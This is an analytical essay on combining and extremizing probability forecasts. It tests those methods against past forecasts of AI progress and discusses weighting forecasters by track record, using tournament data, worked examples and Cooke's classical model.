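Of these forecasts, only the set from 1988 and 1997 has numerical probabilities for outcomes more than ten years away. The million forecasts in the *PNAS* study all fall within a single decade. At 25 years, the 1988 and 1997 set contains 82 questions and 14 changes, and the changes are not independent. Pakistan and North Korea each count twice because the researchers asked about them in both years, and Pakistan's nuclear tests followed India's in 1998.

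Chance can shift the best-fitting factor for a calibrated crowd even with 100 questions, and it matters much more with 30. If such a crowd says 80% on each of 30 fully independent long-range questions, 24 of the events happen on average, but in 96% of cases the number falls anywhere from 20 to 28. These are the factors an analyst would fit:

| Events that happen, out of 30 | Best-fitting factor | An 80% forecast becomes |
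|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 22 | 0.73 | 73% |
| 24 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 26 | 1.35 | 87% |
| 28 | 1.90 | 93% |

So chance alone could make the analyst extremize almost as strongly as some of the tournament studies recommend, or pull the forecasts halfway back to 50%. The usual approximation for the standard error of a fitted factor shows how this changes with the number of questions n and the forecast p:

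$$\text{SE}(a) \approx \frac{1}{\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 30 forecasts of 80%, the standard error of the estimated extremizing factor is 0.33. With 30 forecasts of 70%, which are less informative about the factor, the standard error is 0.47, and the 95% range runs from about 0.1 to 1.9. To estimate the factor to within 0.2 at 95% confidence, the analyst would need about 310 independent questions with forecasts of 80%.

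The range is even wider if the analyst also fits a shift or a pivot, or if the answers depend on one another. Thirty questions about AI in 2045 might all depend on how fast computing power grows. If they were equivalent to only ten independent questions, and a calibrated crowd gave each event an 80% chance, all ten would happen 11% of the time. In those cases, the best-fitting extremizing factor would be infinite.

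## How have aggregate forecasts of AI progress turned out, and what would extremizing have done to them?

Questions about AI progress resolve much sooner than questions about borders 25 years ahead, and many ask about things no AI system had done when people made the forecasts. In 2022, for example, no AI system had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. Such questions are the closest thing to a test of how crowd forecasts, and corrections to them, perform on unprecedented technology. They are still easier than a question about transformative AI, because forecasters can usually extend the trend in a benchmark's earlier scores.

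### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. They forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity, with horizons from about two years to 2100. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their arguments, and the institute rewarded good arguments as well as accuracy (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

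The institute's group forecasts are medians from the final stage, after participants had seen one another's forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Because the participants had discussed the questions, these medians should need little extremizing, as with the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

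| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average is 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for domain experts. For the three benchmarks, each figure is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since the probability of any exact score would be tiny. Even a well-calibrated crowd will give 10% or less to one such result in ten, so none of these numbers alone shows that the forecasts were poor. The expert figures may also come from few people, since only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's other AI questions and nine answered another.

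The same participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million, respectively. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all these questions, so they were closer on climate technology and further off on AI. Moving every technology forecast toward faster progress would have improved the AI forecasts and worsened the climate ones.

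The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, and it did not beat one that extended the current trend. Both algorithms benefited from the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

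An earlier contest had shown the same error on MATH. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the site Hypermind had the largest errors and were still too low in the second year, while machine-learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated.

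### Forecasts made since 2025

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with members of the public and 60 superforecasters. The panel's short-range forecasts have also been too low.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. This score is imprecise because the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving two fewer would have given it 20%, still above the forecast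 for 2026.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated just as quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a time horizon as the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. The longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports the year by which each group gave an 8-hour horizon a 50% chance: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

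People who work on these measurements have made the same mistake. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third among 421 people in a contest to forecast AI in 2025, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours.

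Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI researchers somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

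Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, also criticises his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

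Todd chose which forecasts to review after he knew the outcomes, and he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his review is not a neutral test. But he also lists results that went the other way. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

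### The Millennium Prize Problems

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and by 2025 it had recognised a solution to only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030 the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

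The rules for this question are strict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counts as "solved" only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute does this only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. "Substantially assist" means that five experts in the field would call AI's contribution original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

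Mayland realized that a "yes" for 2027 would need someone to propose a solution before the end of 2025, so he put the chance at 2%. He was pleased that the rule let him "extremize". He had a much better reason to do so than the one behind a fixed extremizing factor. He had found a fact that nearly settled the question, whereas a fixed factor moves a forecast because other crowds were too cautious on other questions.

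His forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median. He gave weight to an early 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away, and he suspected that some panellists had not seen it.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as specialists in the subject, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

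The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved ten weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid. *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026) also reports the verification.

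Few forecasters expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, according to Todd, whose own forecast was 7% by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, months before the first proof, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

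These forecasts were badly wrong about what AI could do, but LEAP's forecasts may still score well. The Clay Institute cannot recognise either proof before September 2028 because of the two-year wait, so the 2027 question should resolve "no", and forecasts near zero would score well. The 2030 question could resolve either way, since the institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI has also said it will not seek the prize.

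Alexander reports the 5% forecast without the question's wording or resolution rules. He counts the forecast as a failure, which suggests that the question did not require recognition by the Clay Institute. If the question did require it, it will resolve "no" and 5% was a good forecast.

### Forecasts that were close or too bold

The record is not uniformly one of underestimation. In the contest where Cotra came third, the 421 participants forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results:

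| Benchmark | Best score before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

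Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Outside the benchmarks, the participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Most of these participants had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half of the group expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may have done well partly because they already expected fast progress. But among them, people who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than the rest.

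*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred, though it was one story of rapid progress and not an aggregate forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), reports that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 their estimate was nearer 75%, so developments that the scenario expected to take a year took about 16 months. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and growth in computing power was mostly on pace. METR's time horizon at 80% success also kept pace with a central trajectory from the writers' April 2025 model, though it was well behind the curve on the graph they first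 published, which contained an error.

Older evidence is mixed too. In a survey six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The latest revenue forecasts were too low, so lowering economic forecasts to correct for the tournament's errors would have made them worse.

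Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the benchmarks themselves, which he thinks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He compares estimates of METR's time horizon with data OpenAI and Google have published on how well their models do real research work inside the companies. At 80% success, he puts the best models' METR time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The equivalent figures are about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google, so the METR figure is 133 and 177 times as long. When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

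Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed from another index of AI ability, not measured by METR, and some of the tasks employees gave the models may have been impossible for anyone. But if Naam is even roughly right, the direction of the forecasters' error depends on the measure. LEAP's forecast of 3.5 hours was too low for the benchmark but would have been far too high for the work AI could reliably do inside a company. Questions about transformative AI are closer to the second measure, because AI changes society by doing real work.

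### Rescoring the forecasts

Extremizing would have made the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for an Olympiad gold less accurate. Multiplying its log odds of −3.75 by 1.73, a factor forecasters have used on Metaculus questions, gives −6.49, which is a probability of 0.15%. Because the event happened, the log score would have worsened from 3.8 to 6.5.

| Question | Group | Forecast | Extremized | Log score before | Log score after |
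|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Superforecasters | 9.3% | 1.9% | 2.38 | 3.96 |
| MATH | Domain experts | 21.4% | 9.5% | 1.54 | 2.35 |
| MMLU | Superforecasters | 7.2% | 1.2% | 2.63 | 4.43 |
| MMLU | Domain experts | 25% | 13.0% | 1.39 | 2.04 |
| QuALITY | Superforecasters | 20.1% | 8.4% | 1.60 | 2.48 |
| QuALITY | Domain experts | 43.5% | 38.9% | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.15% | 3.77 | 6.49 |
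| Olympiad gold | Domain experts | 8.6% | 1.6% | 2.45 | 4.11 |

Extremizing worsens the superforecasters' average log score from 2.60 to 4.34, which is equivalent to lowering the probability given to each outcome that occurred from 7.5% to 1.3%. The experts' average goes from 1.55 to 2.36. The Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, rises less, from 0.82 to 0.94 for superforecasters and from 0.58 to 0.73 for experts.

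The calculation treats each benchmark result as a yes/no question about whether AI would reach the score it did. Nobody could have written that question in advance, so the groups' scores overstate how badly they would have done on thresholds fixed beforehand. The Olympiad question does not have this problem.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed included three more questions with fixed terms, on whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in three areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the median was on the right side of 50% for two of the three questions. Extremizing changes the forecasts to 67%, 74% and 19%. This worsens the third forecast's score by more than it improves the other two combined,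 and the average log score worsens from 0.72 to 0.79.

Extremizing lowers the summer 2026 forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems from 5% to 0.6%. If the Navier-Stokes proof counts as a "yes", the forecast's log score worsens from 3.0 to 5.1. If the rules make it a "no", the score improves by only 0.05.

Extremizing does better on questions about rare events that did not happen, which made up much of the tournament. One question was whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2024, and none did.

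| Group | Forecast | Extremized | Improvement in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.014 |
| Nuclear experts | 2% | 0.12% | 0.019 |
| General experts on existential risk | 3.3% | 0.29% | 0.031 |

The gains from extremizing are small compared with the losses here. It lowers the superforecasters' log score by 2.7 on the Olympiad question and raises it by 0.014 on the nuclear one, so offsetting the Olympiad loss would take 189 correct forecasts like the nuclear one. Offsetting the losses on all four AI questions would take about 480, and the whole tournament has only 38 resolved questions so far. Lowering a forecast from 9.3% to 1.9% improves the average log score only if such events happen less than 4.7% of the time.

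Pulling the forecasts toward 50% instead, with a factor of 0.5, raises the superforecasters' 2.3% to 13% and improves their average log score on the four AI questions from 2.60 to 1.51. But the same factor raises the nuclear forecast from 1.5% to 11%, and 43 questions like that one would cancel the gain. The best factor depends almost entirely on how many surprises the question list contains, as it did in the geopolitical tournament, and nobody knows that number in advance.

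The result of extremizing also depends on the pivot. Extremizing LEAP's 20.5% for 2030 away from a pivot of 50% lowers it to 9%. If the panellists would have said 5% before they saw any evidence about AI and mathematics, then the evidence moved them upward, and extremizing away from 5% by the same factor gives 45%. That is close to Mayland's 40%, but the 5% is invented, so the match doesn't show that the method works. Mayland thought of the problems as about 100 years old on average with one solution among them, while his interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, and the two rates would give very different pivots.

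### Errors that everyone shares

All these losses have the same cause. Recall the model in which the evidence points to log odds of T and cautious forecasters report only cT. Now add an error s that everybody makes, such as the belief that AI progress is about to slow down. In a large crowd the individual errors cancel, so the average forecast is cT + s. Extremizing by a = 1/c gives

$$a\,(cT + s) = T + a\,s$$

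Extremizing removes the caution but multiplies the shared error s by a. Adding more people does not reduce that error, because they all share it.

Suppose the evidence in 2022 justified a 40% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025, so that T is −0.41. With an extremizing factor of 1.73, c is 0.58, and cautious forecasters with no shared error would say 44%. Extremizing would correct this to 40%. If they also shared an error of −2 in log odds, they would say 9.7%, and extremizing would lower that to 2.0%, because correcting for their caution also multiplies the shared error by 1.73.

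AI forecasters were prone to the same error because they were looking at the same benchmark charts. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up after 2024 and that he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two trends. Many others had the same doubt. When a whole crowd forecasts the midpoint for this reason, its members have no separate evidence for extremizing to recover, and their average does not show which trend will continue.

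Other causes applied only to particular questions. Some people expected Cybench scores to stay low because they thought companies would avoid publishing results that drew attention to dangerous abilities. Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Both arguments were sensible and could easily spread through a team in discussion.

However, the top quarter of superforecasters in LEAP's survey on LiveCodeBench Pro expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. A median does not reflect how high such forecasts are, and the choice of average can matter as much as extremizing. If three quarters of a crowd give an event a 2% chance and the rest give it 40%, the median is 2%, the geometric mean of odds is 4.7% and the mean is 11.5%. If the event happens, their log scores (lower is better) are 3.9, 3.1 and 2.2, and extremizing the geometric mean of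 odds by 1.73 gives 5.2. The mean would score worst if the event did not happen, but it at least reflects the minority's higher forecast.

How much weight should four misses carry? If the four AI questions were independent and the superforecasters well calibrated, the chance that all four results would land in regions to which they had given 20.1% or less is 0.201⁴, or about 0.16%. That would be strong evidence of a bias. But MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on whether language models would keep improving quickly after 2022. If one common surprise drove all four, the chance could be as high as about 20%, which is no evidence of bias at all. For questions whose outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, a common approximation to the number of independent questions is

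$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent questions. The three increases in OpenAI's risk ratings are probably correlated too, because the company made all of them itself under a single policy.

Forecasters were too low on benchmarks in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and LEAP's surveys, which covered different years, so the case for a lasting bias is stronger than it would be from one tournament alone. But these results all come from a single history, in which companies kept spending more on the same kind of system and it kept working. An analyst has good reason not to push low forecasts of AI progress even lower, but much less basis for choosing how far to raise them. Someone who had learned from the 2022 tournament to raise forecasts of benchmark scores by ten percentage points would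 have improved the next contest's medians for Cybench and OSWorld, but would have pushed the FrontierMath median from almost exact to ten points too high and more than doubled the error on SWE-bench Verified.

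## Does a good record on routine questions pick out good forecasters of technology?

Instead of raising every AI forecast by the same amount, an analyst could give more weight to forecasters who have been accurate in the past. This works only if forecasting skill lasts, and if skill on questions that resolve next month also helps in forecasting technology that nobody has built.

### How soon a record shows skill

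IARPA ran another competition in 2018 and 2019, in which research teams combined human forecasts with machine models. One team studied what an organiser can learn about forecasters before and after their questions resolve. Because there are no scores at the start, the team gave volunteers a set of tests on numerical reasoning, open-mindedness and knowledge of current affairs, which took 51 minutes on average. In 2018, 326 volunteers then made at least five forecasts each on a list of 188 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for 68 days on average.

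The tests helped a little in predicting accuracy. Together with age, gender and education, they explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in 2018, and 11% in 2019, when the team used paid workers recruited online. Education was among the best predictors in the first year but didn't help in the second, perhaps because only 11% of the paid workers had a degree.

In both years, past performance became more informative than the tests once just 20 questions had resolved. In 2018 the best early predictor was how many forecasts someone had made, probably because frequent forecasters were also updating their views. Accuracy became the best predictor after about 40 questions. After 80, all the information together explained 57% of the differences between forecasters in 2018 and 35% in 2019. In 2019 it took 200 questions to reach 53%.

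Those figures depend on a scoring method borrowed from school examinations, which allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others and that every question gets easier as its deadline approaches. In simplified form, the accuracy of person i on question j is

$$\text{accuracy}_{ij} = e_j(t) + \lambda_j\,\theta_i$$

Here e<sub>j</sub>(t) is how easy the question is with time t left, θ<sub>i</sub> is the person's skill, and λ<sub>j</sub> is how much skill matters on that question. In 2018, using a plain average of each person's relative scores instead of this method lowered the explained share from 57% to 34%.

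In this model, weighting forecasters by track record assumes that λ for the new question is above zero, since otherwise a high θ gives a forecaster no advantage on it. Estimating λ requires resolved questions, so nobody can estimate it for "Will transformative AI arrive by 2045?". The researchers left open whether their results would hold outside geopolitics.

### What weighting and selection gain

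Even on geopolitical questions, knowing who is skilled improves the aggregate less than one might expect. When the researchers fitted weights to the earlier questions of each year and applied them to the later ones, every weighted average beat the unweighted one, but in 2018 by only 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations of the daily accuracy scores. Elaborate measures of skill added almost nothing to simple ones.

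The psychologists David Budescu and Eva Chen developed a different weighting rule and tested it on volunteers from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System. They measured how much worse the crowd's score would have been without each person, dropped everyone who made it worse, and weighted the rest by how much they improved it. Suppose five people say 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. The mean of 74% has a Brier score of 0.068. Without the person who said 90%, the mean would be 70% and the score 0.090, so that person contributed 0.022. Someone who always repeats the crowd's view contributes nothing, however accurate the crowd is. The rule beat both the plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy.

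Using Good Judgment Project data, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that a simple mean of survey forecasts was less accurate than a prediction market. Forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and recalibrated the result. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from weighting people by past accuracy.

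Relying on only a few top forecasters can make a forecast worse. A Metaculus employee ranked the site's users by their record before each question opened, then compared a median forecast from the top users with one from everyone else. The top five did worse than the remaining crowd. The top 20 or 30 did better than the rest, but only on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, and they never clearly beat the full crowd. Dropping the lowest-ranked users also made the forecast slightly worse. This may be partly because a large crowd keeps adding new forecasts, while those of a few top users become outdated.

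Bots gave the opposite result. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked 173 forecasting bots on one set of questions, then tested the best of them on 99 others against a team of ten professional human forecasters. Each score was 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the bots' and the professionals' probabilities, so a score of −12 on yes/no questions means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. The best bot alone scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and the scores levelled off at about 50 bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that in the summer the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

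Selection probably helped more here because the bots differed more in quality. Anybody can enter one, and a median of 274 bots depends heavily on the mediocre ones. Many bots also rely on the same few language models, so a hundredth bot adds little new information. One developer, whose bot finished eleventh in spring, included a model partly because its errors differed from the other models' errors.

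The bot result was a proper held-out test, because Metaculus chose the team on one set of questions and scored it on another. But both sets came from the same tournament and the same few months, and typical questions were about things like how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

### Superforecasters outside geopolitics

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a harder test, because its superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions but were asked to forecast AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with experts forecasting in their own fields. On the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not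 statistically significant.

The superforecasters matched specialists in several fields without being specialists themselves. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So a good geopolitical record does identify people who forecast other subjects better than most, but not better than the experts in this study. Individuals in neither group beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

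The median beat a typical individual by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. An organiser with a limited budget would therefore have gained much more from collecting many competent forecasts than from choosing which kind of competent person to ask.

Superforecasters and experts tied on overall accuracy, but superforecasters were closer on climate technology and experts were closer on AI. An analyst who weights the groups by overall accuracy would therefore weight them equally, while one who looks only at AI would give the experts more weight.

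This matters for forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. The table shows how much the weighted mean of the two varies under several rules. In the last two rows, the groups start with equal weights, which are updated by Bayes' theorem by multiplying each group's weight by the probabilities it gave to the four AI results.

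| Basis for the weights | Weight on experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 38 questions, treated as equal | 50% | 5.0% |
| One divided by the Brier score on the four AI questions | 58% | 5.7% |
| Bayes' theorem, four AI results worth 1.3 independent ones | 79% | 7.3% |
| Bayes' theorem, four independent AI results | 98% | 8.9% |

The experts gave the four results together about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. That would be a reason to ignore the superforecasters almost completely if the results were independent, but a much weaker reason if all four reflected the same surprise about language models.

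No choice of weights can raise the aggregate above 9%, because weighting only moves it between the forecasts people have already made. Both groups' forecasts on AI were too low, and weighting cannot correct an error they share.

### Why a correlation near zero proves little

The institute hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

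If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views about 2100, giving more weight to the accurate ones will hardly change the aggregate.

The correlation compares people's accuracy now with their opinions about 2100, and nobody will know for decades which opinions were right. Short-run skill may therefore still be useful over the long run. The correlation would be near zero if the skill did not carry over, but also if skilled forecasters were better at judging long-run risk and the evidence about 2100 was so thin that their estimates still scattered widely.

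The measure of short-run accuracy is noisy too. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability p and another is always δ away from it. On average their Brier scores differ by δ² per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 2δ√(p(1 − p)). The average gap is large enough to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level only when the number of independent questions reaches about

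$$n = \frac{15.4\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Suppose the true probability of each event is 80%, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 65%. Telling them apart reliably takes about 110 questions. On 38 questions, the better forecaster would come out ahead about 88% of the time. If the other forecaster says 75%, it takes nearly 1,000 questions. In IARPA's later competition, 20 questions were enough for past scores to be useful because the volunteers varied a great deal. The tournament's participants had already been selected for skill or knowledge, so the differences between them were smaller and harder to measure.

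The 38 questions were also less informative than their number suggests. Many were about rare events that did not happen. On such a question, a forecaster who said 1% beats one who said 3% by only 0.0008 on the Brier score.

Noise in a measurement pulls correlations toward zero. If r is the true correlation and R is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real skill, the expected measured correlation is r√R. If all 169 participants were included in the comparison, chance alone could produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. If R is 0.3, a measured correlation of zero would then be compatible with a true correlation of up to 0.28. A strong link between skill and views about risk is therefore unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

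Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely moved either side. The group that was more worried about AI had also been more accurate on the four AI questions. Choosing forecasters by their accuracy on those questions alone would therefore produce a more worried panel, but choosing them by their accuracy on all 38 questions would not.

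### Test questions from the same field

Risk analysts have long had a way to choose experts by their record in the relevant field. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which engineers and public-health researchers use for questions with little data, each expert first answers test questions, called seed questions, from the same field as the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will learn them during the study.

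The experts usually answer with numbers. For each quantity they give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true values should fall into the four resulting intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If p<sub>k</sub> are these shares and s<sub>k</sub> are the shares observed over N seed questions, Cooke measures the mismatch as

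$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

For a calibrated expert, 2NI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance. The model weights each expert by this score times an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

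For example, two experts might each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true value falls below the range, eight fall inside it (four on each side of the middle value) and one falls above it. That gives I = 0.044 and a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert is overconfident and gives narrow ranges, with three true values below them, four inside and three above. That gives I = 0.75 and a calibration score of 0.002. The second expert would need an information score hundreds of times higher than the first's to get the same weight, and in practice gets almost none.

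In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies. They computed the weights from most of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated on the held-out questions, so the gain came from narrower ranges.

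This is good evidence for choosing test questions close to the target, but it covers numerical quantities, not probabilities of events. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, note that measuring performance on event probabilities takes many more seed questions, because the scores are unstable. Analysts often leave seed questions out of such studies to avoid tiring the experts. Hanea and colleagues instead weighted people by signs of good judgement that can be measured without knowing any outcomes. Most of their methods beat the plain average and the median, though scores were generally very similar across methods.

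AI progress suits Cooke's approach better than most unprecedented subjects do. Forecasters can give ranges for next year's benchmark scores, company revenue or computing power, and an analyst can score them within months. Todd has published a small record of this kind, covering five forecasts he made for the LEAP panel. Three results fell inside his ranges, and the other two showed faster progress than he had allowed for. A calibrated forecaster would have two or more misses 8% of the time if these were 90% ranges, and 26% of the time if they were 80% ranges. Five questions are too few to show whether he was overconfident, especially since the two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, probably had a common cause.

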